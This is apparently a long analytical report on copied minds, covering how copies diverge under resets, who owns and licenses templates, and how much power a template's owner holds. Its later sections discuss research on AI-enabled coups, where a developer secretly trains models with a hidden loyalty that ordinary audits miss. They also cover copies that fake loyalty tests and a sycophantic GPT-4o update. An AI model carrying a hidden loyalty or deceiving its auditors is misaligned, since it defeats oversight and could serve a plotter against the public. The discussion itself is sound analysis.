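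In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) followed 107 of the fish for four weeks and added the smell of a predator to half the system. The fish exposed to it swam more slowly and stayed closer to shelter, but they differed from each other as much as the rest did. Although the mothers were clones too, which mother a fish came from explained 66% of the variation in swimming speed, but only 2% in time spent near shelter. Laskowski and colleagues had found no effect of the mother on speed, and this experiment had only 13 mothers, so the result needs repeating with more.

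A mother might pass on different amounts of food or hormones, and random events shape each embryo. None of this would happen to copies of a finished brain, so copies would probably differ less at first than the fish did. But scientists kept the fish in tanks that were as similar as possible, while copies could have entirely different jobs. The fish also grew more different over time, which suggests that small differences can reinforce themselves. A copy that happens to enjoy its first negotiation may ask for more and become a negotiator, while its twin stays in the back office.

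### A model of resets

How far copies diverge depends on how much time they have. A *reset* replaces a changed copy with a fresh copy of the template, which removes any divergence that had built up.

Take one trait, such as caution, and measure how far a copy is from its template. If the changes are random, they partly cancel, and a copy that has been changing for four years is typically only twice as far away as one that has been changing for one year. The *squared* distance therefore grows steadily, by an amount *v* a year. Suppose that owners reset copies at random moments, at a rate of *r* a year (here *r* is a rate, not a correlation), so that a copy lasts 1/*r* years on average. If the average squared distance is *D*, it gains *v* each year from experience and loses *rD* from resets. It stops changing when the two are equal:

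*D* = *v*/*r*

If copies last ten years on average, *r* is 0.1 and *D* is 10*v*. If they last a week, *r* is 52 and *D* is *v*/52. *D* is therefore about 520 times larger for the longer-lived copies, and their ordinary distance from the template is about 23 times larger.

If the variance between the original people is set to 1, the correlation between two copies of the same template, in a population with many templates, is 1/(1 + *D*). The table uses two invented values of *v*. With *v* = 0.02, copies would need 26 years of separate life to become as different as average identical twins. That value is probably too high for an adult's temperament, since twins' differences include those from before birth. With *v* = 1, a single year changes a copy as much as the typical difference between originals, which might suit knowledge about a job.

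| Average life of a copy | Correlation in temperament (*v* = 0.02) | Correlation in job knowledge (*v* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One week | above 0.999 | 0.98 |
| One year | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Ten years | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Fifty years | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Copies that run for ten years without a reset would know very different things but still have much the same temperament. If they were reset every week, their knowledge would stay alike too.

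Real minds may not drift at random. If each copy keeps moving in its own direction, as when one studies law and another medicine, its distance from the template grows in proportion to time. Copies that last ten years would be about 270,000 times further from the template in squared distance than copies that last a week. If people instead tend to return to a settled temperament, long lives add less distance. For example, if a copy lost a tenth of its squared distance each year even without resets, the ratio between ten-year and one-week copies would fall from 520 under random drift to about 260.

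### Short lives and second chances

Hanson's spurs are short-lived copies. A few hours leave a spur almost no time to diverge, so before it ends, it is supposed to ask itself whether it wants to remember the afternoon, rather than whether it should die.

But a spur is copied from the em that needed help, which may have left the clan's original template long ago. Hanson expects most ems to be most productive somewhere between 50 and a few centuries of experience. (At the typical speed he expects, a thousand times a human's, an em would live a century in about five weeks.) If an em has worked on its own for 50 years, its spurs start with all the differences from the rest of the clan that it has built up in that time. Spurs therefore preserve the variety among the ems that make them, though they don't add to it.

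How much any two of those ems differ depends on how long ago they split from the same mind. If a clan trains one em and then copies it, as Hanson expects, a thousand engineers copied after ten years of training share the same history for those ten years.

Reversion would narrow the range further. Hanson suggests that when an em is depressed or lovesick, its clan or employer might go back to a version saved before the trouble began instead of trying to cure it. This removes the copies that have changed most, at least in ways that harm their work. Suppose an owner reverts every copy whose caution strays more than half a unit from the template's, in either direction. With *v* at 0.02, a copy would reach that limit after 12.5 years on average. The average squared distance from the template would be about 0.04, compared with 0.25 if the owner reset copies equally often but at random moments. An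 owner could therefore keep copies very similar with few resets by resetting only those that have drifted furthest.

Hanson's clans would also give members advice drawn from the lives of millions of similar copies. An em about to marry or change jobs could find out how the choice had worked out for others almost exactly like it. Good advice of this kind would lead many copies to make the same choice. Hanson also expects some pressure to differ, since ems would want to show off what distinguishes them as members of a particular team.

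### Merging what copies learn

Resetting a copy discards its experience, including anything useful it has learned. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel describes a central mind that would keep what its copies learned by collecting written summaries, exchanging the models' internal representations, or editing its own weights directly. He compares this to Tesla's self-driving software, which learns from the driving records of millions of drivers.

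Merging every night limits variety almost as much as resetting every night. With *r* at 365, copies would be about 3,650 times closer to their template, in squared distance, than if they lasted ten years. The template would change quickly as it absorbed each day's lessons, so the copies could learn a lot together without becoming any less alike.

Patel expects copies to have specialities, such as running a data centre, but the owner chose these and can recreate them at will. These specialities are unlikely to include a doubt that the central mind never had, unless a copy develops one through its work and the central mind takes it seriously when the copy reports back.

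Copies might merge what they learn only with other copies in the same company. Patel argues that once anyone can copy skilled workers, a firm's main advantage over its rivals will be the data and knowledge that only it has. Firms would then have good reason not to share what their copies learn. A template licensed to a hundred rivals could become a hundred versions that know different things, though they would all have started with the same blind spots.

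### Descendants of one AI model

Current AI models reset much more often than Hanson's ems. A chatbot starts each conversation from the same weights, so a copy that ran hour-long conversations nonstop for a year would go back to its template 8,760 times.

Developers can make lasting changes to a model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on narrower material. The closest thing to a test of how this affects a model's mistakes is a pair of Llama models in Kim and colleagues' data, which gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Meta seems likely to have built the newer model on the older one. If so, the newer model gained a major new skill, reading images, but kept nearly all the same mistakes. This is thin evidence, because it comes from one pair and the questions may have tested mostly what the older model already knew. But it fits the idea that extra training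 easily changes a model's skills and may leave its blind spots alone. The many thousands of published descendants of Alibaba's Qwen models could have very different skills and still make the same mistakes.

### When separate lives would be enough

Divergence could restore a good deal of variety if copies lived for decades, did different work, and rarely went back to the template or merged what they had learned. It would help most with mistakes that come from missing knowledge. If a template knows nothing about a rare disease, some of a thousand copies working in different clinics will probably have seen a case, and a hospital could ask them.

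Learning from experience would help less with a fault that makes a copy misread its own experience. An overconfident doctor may put each patient's bad result down to bad luck, and so be no less confident after 30 years of practice. Random changes also leave the average where it was. If the template is too trusting, some copies will become warier and others even more trusting, so a vote among all of them will still come out too trusting. An employer who wanted a suspicious auditor would have to find one of the warier copies.

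Long lives wouldn't make copies grow far apart if employers kept choosing the same parents for new ones. Suppose a firm lets a thousand copies work separately for a year, then replaces them all with a thousand copies of whichever did best, and does this every year. The population would move further from the original template each year, but no two copies would ever have more than a year of separate experience.

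## Who would own a template, and on what terms could it be copied?

The owner of a template decides how many copies run, what they work on and when to reset them. If a company pays to scan an engineer and sells her copies' work, the engineer, the company and the copies all have a claim to the template, and some people would want it to belong to the public or to nobody. Hanson told Gizmodo that supply and demand set the price of a trade but not who owns what, so they can't show whether ems would be slaves or free citizens. The choice of owner would affect how many copies there are.

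### How the owner affects the number of copies

As an invented example, suppose that a template has no close rival and that running a copy costs $1 an hour. At a price of $1 an hour, buyers want 100 million hours of its work a year, and they want 10 million fewer for every dollar added to the price. Each copy works 2,000 hours a year. The buyers' gain is what the work is worth to them minus what they pay.

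| Who decides about copying | Price per hour | Copies at work | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so anyone may copy | $1 | 50,000 | Buyers $500 million |
| Each copy, which accepts any job paying $1 above its running cost | $2 | 45,000 | Copies $90 million, buyers $405 million |
| One owner who wants the most profit | $6 | 25,000 | Owner $250 million, buyers $125 million |
| The scanned person, who charges a royalty to one firm that adds its own margin | $8.50 | 12,500 | Person $125 million, firm $62.5 million, buyers $31 million |

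Free copying gives buyers the greatest benefit and produces the most copies. But no company would pay $200 million for a scan or a training run if rivals could copy the result the next day, so governments or donors would have to fund it.

The second row follows an example in Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads, where a contract lawyer keeps copying herself, even when the copies start out in debt for their hardware, until wages fall to the lowest amount she would accept. Hanson thought a few people like her would be enough to lower every contract lawyer's pay.

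Any owner that wants the revenue, whether a person, a firm or a state, would make the number of copies in the third row. A state could instead charge only the running cost, which gives the first row. The copies could also own their template jointly and limit their numbers to keep the price up, as Hanson expected some families of copies to do. They would then share the $250 million. However, members who cared only about their own pay would stop copying much sooner, because each copy earns $5 an hour above its running cost when there are 25,000 copies but would earn almost $10 if there were only two.

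Splitting the rights between the person and the firm leads to the fewest copies, because each adds a markup without considering the sales the other loses. Together they make $187.5 million, less than a single owner would. They could avoid this loss if the firm paid the person a flat fee instead of a royalty. Expensive copies also leave more work for other templates, so a rule that looks wasteful in the table might keep more kinds of minds employed.

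### A royalty for each hour

Most templates would have rivals. Suppose a star engineer, Ines, licenses her scan for a royalty on every hour a copy works. Any copy costs $2 an hour to run, and a copy of Ines does 10% more work per hour than a copy of the next-best engineer, Tom.

If Tom asks for a royalty of $40 an hour, an hour of his copy's work costs a firm $42, including $2 to run the copy. An hour of her copy's work is worth 10% more, or $46.20, so she can charge a royalty of up to $44.20. If she charges any less, every firm chooses her copy and Tom earns nothing. He therefore cuts his royalty to $30, which lowers her limit to $33.20. Another working copy takes none of Tom's time, so he gains from any royalty above zero and can keep cutting. When his royalty reaches zero, his copy costs $2 an hour, hers is worth $2.20, and she can charge at most 20 cents.

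The 20 cents an hour is the value of Ines's lead, and it doesn't depend on how much engineers used to earn or how useful bridges are. If a million copies work 2,000 hours a year each, she receives $400 million a year, while the firms' customers get nearly all the benefit of cheap engineering. If hardware becomes ten times cheaper, her royalty falls to 2 cents an hour.

Her lead is worth far more if extra hours from Tom's copies can't make up for it. Suppose her bridge design takes 5,000 hours and saves $1 million of steel that Tom's copies would never find a way to save. A firm would pay up to $200 an hour more for her copies than for Tom's.

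Scanning more people would usually shrink the best one's lead over the second-best. If ability follows a bell curve and a company scans ten people at random, that lead averages about half a standard deviation. With a thousand people it averages about 0.3. Ines could keep her royalty up only by agreeing with Tom and everyone close behind him not to undercut one another.

The contract would also have to define an hour, because Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human and so does a thousand hours of work in one hour of clock time. Ines would need a way to count the copies too. When Gizmodo asked Hanson about minimum wages for ems, he said that the further they rose above market wages, the more eagerly businesses would use hidden copies, and that stopping this might take draconian enforcement. A royalty would also tempt firms to hide copies, though 20 cents an hour would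 tempt them much less than $200.

### Stolen minds and free ones

A thief who runs a stolen copy of Ines avoids paying her royalty, so the value of her lead also limits what the thief can gain from her labour. If anyone can license Tom for free, there is no reason to steal him for his labour.

Thieves might also want a mind for reasons other than its labour. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most ems to fear that "mind theft" could lead to torture, slavery, lost investments and exposed secrets, such as any client passwords Tom knows. He also expects the crime to provoke great moral outrage. In his 1994 essay, he suggested that pirates who steal a single copy of an upload might make millions more and torture them into working in hidden places. He thought uploads might therefore prefer physical bodies, with skulls rigged to destroy their contents if anyone broke in, and might refuse to travel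 as data without strong encryption.

Other ems in Hanson's scenario let anyone copy and run them. His example is "open source lovers", who give every em a decent romantic partner to fall back on. A free template also limits what everyone else can charge. If someone as able as Ines gave herself away, the royalty on Ines would fall to zero. People might do this for fame, out of generosity, or because they liked the idea of a billion descendants. But they could hardly take the offer back once the file had spread, and they couldn't stop a cruel user from running a copy.

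### Trained models

AI developers protect their weights mainly by keeping them secret. Trade secret law punishes the theft of valuable information if its owner took reasonable steps to guard it. It doesn't stop a rival from developing the same thing independently, and it offers little protection once the secret is public. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted a link to them on a public message board.

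Copyright may not do much to stop people from copying a template. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, but a training program sets a model's weights automatically, so it is unsettled whether weights qualify. If they don't, the licence that comes with an open-weight model is only a contract, and someone who gets the file from a third party may never have agreed to it.

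Licences for open weights differ widely. Under Meta's Llama licences, companies that had over 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask for permission. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. R1 is therefore closer than Llama to Hanson's free ems.

The people whose writing trained a model are in a weaker position than Ines. In 2025 an American judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that downloading pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle the case. That came to about $3,000 a book, paid once regardless of how many copies of the model run.

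### Faces and voices

Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In 1988 a federal appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue Ford, whose advertising agency had hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her after Midler turned down the job. But protection varies by state, and there is no federal right of publicity.

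The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right protecting a person's name, image, likeness and voice. Senators and representatives from both parties reintroduced it on 20 May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June, according to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice*. The full Senate votes next. Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026) reports that the right would last up to 70 years after death and that platforms hosting unauthorised replicas could owe up to $750,000 per work. Three Republican senators raised concerns about free speech, and Ted Cruz wanted protection for political satire.

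Mondaq's *Proposed Federal Act Would Protect Individuals Against AI-Generated Fakes* quotes the bill as covering a realistic computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness" of a person. The bill would probably cover a copy of Ines who joined a video meeting with her face and voice, but it would not cover one who designed bridges under another name and communicated in writing, even though her skill is what makes the template valuable.

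People could license this right while alive, but it could be transferred outright only after their death. That would protect a living actor from signing it away. It would protect Ines less, because Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. She would be dead by the time her template existed, and her heirs could sell the right.

Denmark's culture minister introduced a similar bill, L 49, on 8 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?*, it would forbid publishing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance, voice or movements without consent until 50 years after the person's death. Publishers would have to show that they had consent, and people could withdraw it for future publication, though contracts might limit this. Satire would generally remain legal. RTV Slon's *Danska želi zabraniti AI lažne snimke građana* reports that the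 bill went to committee after its first reading ended on 22 October, and that it is planned to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The Danish bill concerns publication, so a firm that ran copies privately and sold only their designs would probably escape it. Critics also doubt that copyright law is the right place for it. A parliamentary question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) cites the law professor Bernt Hugenholtz and points to an apparent paradox, that the bill is meant to stop people sharing imitations while copyright traditionally encourages sharing through licences and payment. A scanned person might want to forbid all copies or to sell as many as possible.

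Actors have come closest to negotiating a price for copies of themselves. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in 2023 partly because members feared that studios would copy them digitally without paying them more, according to Music Times' *U.S. Revives 'No Fakes Act' as AI Voice and Face Cloning Expands* (2026). Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio that scanned an actor during a job needed the actor's consent to a reasonably specific description of how the copy would be used, and had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked.

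That is a full wage, far more than what one actor's advantage over the next is worth. The union can get it because it also bargains for the actor's rivals, which prevents the undercutting that ruined Tom. A union of scanned engineers could try the same, but one good template outside the union could take most of the work.

### Cells and seeds

Courts have been less generous to people whose bodies turned out to be valuable. In 1976 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia. His doctor developed a cell line from it, which the university patented without telling him. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the state's supreme court held that Moore couldn't claim the cells as his stolen property, partly because such claims might burden researchers who had used cells in good faith. But he could sue the doctor for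 hiding a financial interest. By that reasoning, a company that misled Ines about her scan might owe her damages but no share of the template.

In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from Henrietta Lacks, a cancer patient, without her knowledge. The cells kept dividing, and laboratories around the world still use them. Her estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific in 2021, arguing that the company had unjustly enriched itself by selling them. The two sides settled in 2023 on confidential terms, and the case set no precedent.

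Seeds raise a different problem because any buyer can make more of them. Under the main international treaty on plant breeders' rights, a breeder controls the sale of a new variety for at least 20 years, or 25 for trees and vines. Other breeders may use it to create new varieties, but they need permission to sell one that is "essentially derived" from it. Countries may let farmers replant seed from their own harvest. Applied to templates, these rules would let a rival learn from a copy to build a different mind, but the rival would still need permission from Ines's owner to sell a lightly retrained copy of her.

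Patents are stricter. Monsanto sold soybeans that survived the weedkiller glyphosate, on condition that farmers didn't replant seed from the harvest. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, wanted to save money on a risky late crop, so he bought cheap soybeans intended for consumption, planted them, killed the plants that lacked Monsanto's trait, and saved seed from the survivors. According to Justia's *Bowman v. Monsanto Co* (2013), he defended himself with patent exhaustion, the rule that someone who buys a patented article may use or resell it. The justices unanimously rejected this defense because, as Elena Kagan wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowman v. Monsanto Co* (2013), a sale doesn't let the buyer "make new copies".

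Bowman had also argued that soybeans copy themselves, but Kagan answered that he had planted and tended them. A firm that bought one copy of Ines would therefore probably not be allowed to make a second. Kagan left open what would happen if an invention copied itself outside the buyer's control, as might happen if the copy of Ines made a second on her own initiative. She would then be both the patented article and the one copying it.

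### When the copies object

Suppose Ines signs the licence on Monday, has a scan that leaves her unharmed, and goes home. On Tuesday a thousand copies start work. Each remembers signing and looking forward to the money, but only the original Ines receives it. The firm says the copies agreed. A copy could answer that Ines agreed to somebody else's labour, or that if the contract binds the copies, they should also own a share of her house. In Hanson's 1994 example, the original keeps the painting, the spouse and the job, and the copy starts from scratch, though under a licence like Ines's it might still inherit the obligation to work.

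A firm would be vulnerable if the copies refused to work, since whatever persuaded one would probably persuade many others on the same day. But the firm could reset the ones that refused and describe the job differently next time. The new copies would not remember the dispute, so outsiders would learn of it only if someone had kept a record.

Hanson argues that owning ems as slaves would bring little profit, since wages would be close to the cost of running them. That is true of Tom, whose copies earn $2 an hour and cost $2 an hour. The argument is much weaker for a template with a large lead, because the owner of an unpaid copy would keep the 20 cents or $200 that Ines could have charged. Templates with large leads would also be copied most in a market.

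At Econlib, Caplan argued that employers' only selfish reason to treat workers well is that they don't know how much each could do, and that copying removes this reason. An owner could start a few dozen copies, threaten them, see what they achieved, and demand the same from all the others. He also doesn't think ems would be conscious, in which case no one would suffer. A commenter replied that monitoring would be hard. If ems run a thousand times faster than their human owner, an owner who checks on them daily sees them about once every three years of their time. Threats might then work for routine tasks but work badly for managers, whose work is hard to compare.

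Existing law gives copies little protection. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery, but in 2012 a federal judge dismissed a suit on behalf of five SeaWorld orcas, ruling that the ban protects only humans. A court might treat emulations differently, since they would remember being human and could testify. If it did, the rules for people would apply, and courts generally can't force anyone to work, even someone who signed a contract.

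Property law treats a template as a thing, like a recording or a bag of seed, which works while the template is in storage. But a running copy may be a person, and nobody can own a person. One compromise would let a company own the file but not any mind started from it. Every copy could then quit, so the company would have to make staying worthwhile.

The right to quit is of little use to a copy who can't pay for hardware to run on. At $2 an hour, running continuously costs $17,520 a year. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, so a retired copy running at a thousandth of that speed would cost about $18 a year. A million retired copies of Ines would cost about $17.5 million a year, or roughly 4% of her $400 million in royalties.

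## How much power would the owner of a widely copied template hold?

An owner's control over the copies of a popular template may matter more than the royalties. The owner can withdraw copies that other people depend on, change the values of every copy with one update, and, if copies have a say in politics, speak for millions of minds. A check on one of these powers may not limit another. A rival template, for instance, does a lot to hold down prices but very little to expose a hidden loyalty in the copies.

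### Charging for use

Even with a close rival, Ines earned $400 million a year from a royalty of 20 cents an hour on a million copies. With a billion copies, it would earn $400 billion. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, estimated that the 2024 federal elections cost about $16 billion. An owner with almost no power over any single customer could therefore still outspend everyone else in politics.

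An owner also chooses who gets a new template first. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. If AI models become as necessary as electricity, governments could apply some of the rules for public utilities to them. In the United States, for example, utilities must charge similar customers the same price for the same service. Korinek and Vipra also suggest common technical standards, which would make it easier for a company to switch its software to another developer's model.

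### Withdrawing copies

The owner's threat to cut off one customer would be more believable than a threat to cut off everybody, which would end all its income. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each pay $1 million a year for copies of the same administrator. Cutting off one hospital would cost the owner 0.1% of its income, but the hospital might have to close for weeks. The owner could bully the hospitals one at a time unless they agreed to leave together or kept copies of another template ready.

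OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows how much influence users can have. In August 2025 the company replaced the model, which many people liked for its warm and flattering manner, with GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that it had restored the model partly because some subscribers needed more time to move their work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

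Small (2026) reported that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, which relays a Wired report, describes Chinese fans who threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank. It also cites Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who analysed nearly 1,500 X posts from the week of the first withdrawal. Over 33% called the chatbot more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion. These figures come from people who cared enough to post, so they don't describe the typical user.

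The 0.1% is also a little misleading because most users couldn't choose GPT-4o. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* reports that free users had already lost it when GPT-5 arrived. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. That is still a small minority, and this time OpenAI didn't give way. Customers had the most influence when many objected on the same day, and much less after most had moved on.

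OpenAI had good reasons to retire the model. Critics said it agreed with users regardless of the consequences, and Small notes that several wrongful-death lawsuits mention it. Without the power to withdraw a template, an owner couldn't remove a dangerous one.

Some users tried to get around the decision by building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. They could only imitate the model, because OpenAI has never released its weights. Eight months later the campaign was still going, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位 [QbitAI], 2026). One supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models but keep its training methods secret. Software developers can still pay for direct access to some versions of GPT-4o, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026)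 reports that this will end in January 2027.

### Changing every copy at once

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. People noticed quickly because the change showed up in ordinary conversations, but a change meant to stay hidden would be harder to catch.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought. Anyone who seizes power today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter would no longer need all those people to agree. A developer might secretly train systems to favour one person while they appeared to serve everyone. Those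 systems might then help build their successors and pass on that loyalty. Davidson and colleagues also worry about systems openly loyal to a leader, and about a few people having sole access to the most capable systems.

A plot is much easier to keep secret if it relies on copies instead of people. Suppose a plotter needs 1,000 human officials, and each has a 1% chance of reporting the plot. The chance that nobody reports it is about one in 23,000. If the officials are copies and only five engineers know about the hidden loyalty, each with the same 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 95%.

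Ordinary testing might not reveal the loyalty either. If it affects behaviour in one situation in a million, an auditor who runs 10,000 randomly chosen tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A better auditor would simulate the situations that matter most, such as an order to arrest a legislature, and check who had access to the training process. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits of this kind, along with public rules about what AI systems must refuse to do. There is no public evidence that any widely used model has a hidden loyalty, and it may be hard to train a model to have one without leaving traces.

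### Selecting for loyalty

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an owner of emulations could find a loyal one and copy it, perhaps without altering its mind at all. The owner saves a candidate, puts copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspects their software as they respond. If the saved state passes, it becomes the template. Frequent resets then keep experience from changing the copies' values. Shulman writes that billions of such copies could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with perhaps one copy to watch each of the other residents. They could enforce a permanent dictatorship or a liberal constitution.

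He calls a group of related ems that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a *superorganism*. He thinks competition would favour such groups, because an employer could always use a worker saved at its most alert and delete it when it tired. With wages close to the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid other ems for computers. They might also be more willing to go to war. If a first strike would win but retaliation would destroy 90% of the attackers, ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism could treat the loss as routine deletion and make more copies.

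Copying makes loyal staff far easier to find. If one candidate in 1,000 is truly loyal, a ruler who wants a million loyal human guards has to search a billion people, but a ruler who can copy guards needs to find only one. But if 1% of the disloyal candidates can fake their way through the loyalty tests, about ten pretenders will pass for every loyal candidate, and a ruler who copied one of those who passed would have a 91% chance of arming a million disloyal guards. More tests would help, especially since a tester can restart a copy so that it never learns from earlier tests, but a good enough liar might pass them all.

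Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that species and human organisations often achieve strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one central mind, workers can't adapt to different jobs, and the group innovates less. Minds selected for devotion might also lose some mental agility. He thinks contracts and property rights would provide most of the benefits that Shulman expects from shared values, with much smaller drawbacks.

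These are good reasons to doubt that one superorganism would take over an economy. They matter less for guards and police, who don't need to be very inventive. A ruler who fears losing power may also accept less productive officials if they are loyal.

### Resetting a whole community

If one rebellious copy is reset, other people still remember what it did. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines a reset that would erase those memories too. Whoever ran the virtual world where a community lived could program it to return everyone and everything in it to an earlier state if, for example, a new ruler took over or a different religion became dominant. Outsiders could still destroy or hack the computers, but perhaps not if they were light years away. Karnofsky finds the idea disturbing, though he notes that the same method could stop any dictator from gaining power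 or protect basic rights permanently.

The ruler would have to decide how far back to reset people. A reset to the previous day would lose little work, but it would leave people with the grievances that led them to revolt, and they might revolt again. Going back ten years might remove the grievances, but it would also erase ten years of learning. A community that often reset its people that far would fall behind its neighbours, which matters if the neighbours can reach its computers.

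### One person, many votes

Hanson's em scenario led researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to ask, in *Ideas wanted*, whether democracy could or should survive if one person can be copied repeatedly. The question is hard because, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, digital minds could soon outnumber humans, and if they have the same moral status, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including over taxes and property.

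Equal welfare payments would cause a similar problem. Suppose a country divides $200 billion a year equally among 10 million people, so each gets $20,000. If a billion digital minds gain an equal claim, each payment falls to about $198. A person couldn't live on that, though it might be enough to run a slow digital mind.

Elections would be cheap to win if every copy could vote. In a country with 10 million voters, someone could start 11 million copies of herself and outvote everyone else. At $2 an hour per copy and an hour to vote, this would cost $22 million. Shulman and Bostrom expect that countries would change their constitutions to prevent this, perhaps by making the creator share her one vote with all her copies. They argue that such limits needn't discriminate against digital minds, because humans would accept similar ones. If people could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes,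 governments would surely ration births or require parents to put down money for each child's upkeep.

Vote-sharing removes the reason to make copies just to win elections, but it would leave each of those 11 million copies with less than a ten-millionth of a vote even after 30 years of separate life. A country could instead give copies a full vote after 18 years, as it does with children, but then an owner could start a million copies and wait 18 years for them to get the vote.

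The owner might choose the template, shape its values and decide how many copies to run. If copies could vote, the owner could create its own electorate, but if they couldn't, millions of minds might live under laws they had no say in.

Shulman and Bostrom think that humans and digital minds could both do very well, since even 0.01% of a vastly richer economy could leave humans far better off than they are now. The hard part is making such an arrangement last once humans are outnumbered. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds that have good lives and want to uphold the arrangement. This raises a worry about engineering consent, much as many people would object to genetically engineering children to be obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that it may be less objectionable with digital minds, because designers have to give them some preferences anyway and might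 be able to avoid causing inner conflict. But a company could use the same technique to create voters who support the company.

An owner could influence elections even if copies could not vote. Suppose 50 million people vote, 40% of them ask one AI model about the candidates, and an update persuades 1% of those to switch from one candidate to the other. That moves 200,000 votes and changes the margin by 400,000. If people asked several models with different owners, a slant in one would affect fewer voters, and comparing the answers might reveal it.

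### Many templates under one owner

Rival templates limit an owner's power to charge for copies or withdraw them, and today's AI market has several large suppliers. Open weights limit both powers further, because the developer cannot recall or update a file once it has been downloaded. However, a loyalty trained into a template before its release would be in every downloaded copy, though outsiders could study the weights for signs of it.

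Law works best when victims know they have been harmed. A hospital knows when its supplier cuts it off and can sue for breach of contract, but nobody sues over the copies' secret loyalty to the template's owner if they haven't discovered it. Law also depends on people to enforce it, and if the police are copies of the template, the lawbreaker may be the template's owner.

Copies that all refuse could be a very strong check on an illegal order, since human soldiers often split over whether to obey. But copies of an obedient template would never refuse, and an owner who can choose or retrain the template has a good chance of removing this check before giving the order.

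Counting templates doesn't show who controls them. Suppose ten companies in one country each run their own copies of the same free template and do equal shares of the work. In another country, one company runs copies of ten different templates, and each template does an equal share.

| What happens | One template, ten owners | Ten templates, one owner |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden fault in one template stops its copies | All the work stops | A tenth stops |
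| One owner withdraws its copies | A tenth stops | All the work stops |
| One owner changes its copies' loyalties | A tenth of the copies change | All the copies change |

The copies in the second country might have very different ideas and catch each other's mistakes, yet all obey the same person. A commenter on Hanson's post made a similar point, that members of a superorganism could disagree about nearly everything as long as they put its commands first. A customer who buys from two suppliers for safety should therefore check who owns each template as well as how different the templates are.

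Shulman's proposal for enforcing treaties shows why separate ownership matters. Two states that distrust each other, each run by its own superorganism, would send out joint inspection teams with copies from both. Any member could warn the world about a violation. Messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them, and regular resets would stop the inspectors from using what they learned to attack the country they had inspected. If both superorganisms belonged to one owner, all the inspectors could keep quiet about the same violations.

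## Is variety among minds good in itself?

A company that runs several templates protects itself against shared mistakes, may get a wider range of ideas, and can avoid depending on one owner. In each case variety is *instrumentally* good, or good for what it brings. If a varied population would still be better than a population of copies that was safe and inventive and that nobody abused, then variety is also good for its own sake.

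People often call variety among minds good in itself, but the phrase has two meanings. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* separates the value something has for its own sake from the value that depends only on its internal properties. The difference matters because whether a mind is unusual depends on which other minds exist. A scan of a shy beekeeper would be the same file in a world full of shy beekeepers, but it would no longer be unusual.

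### Alice many times, or many people once

In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) designed a thought experiment that removes any benefits variety might bring. Alice, Bob and many others are 21 and dying of a disease that has not damaged their brains, and there is just enough time to scan them. Somebody can then continue Alice's life as an emulation *N* times, or continue the lives of *N* different people once each. All the people are equally admirable, and all the lives would be equally good.

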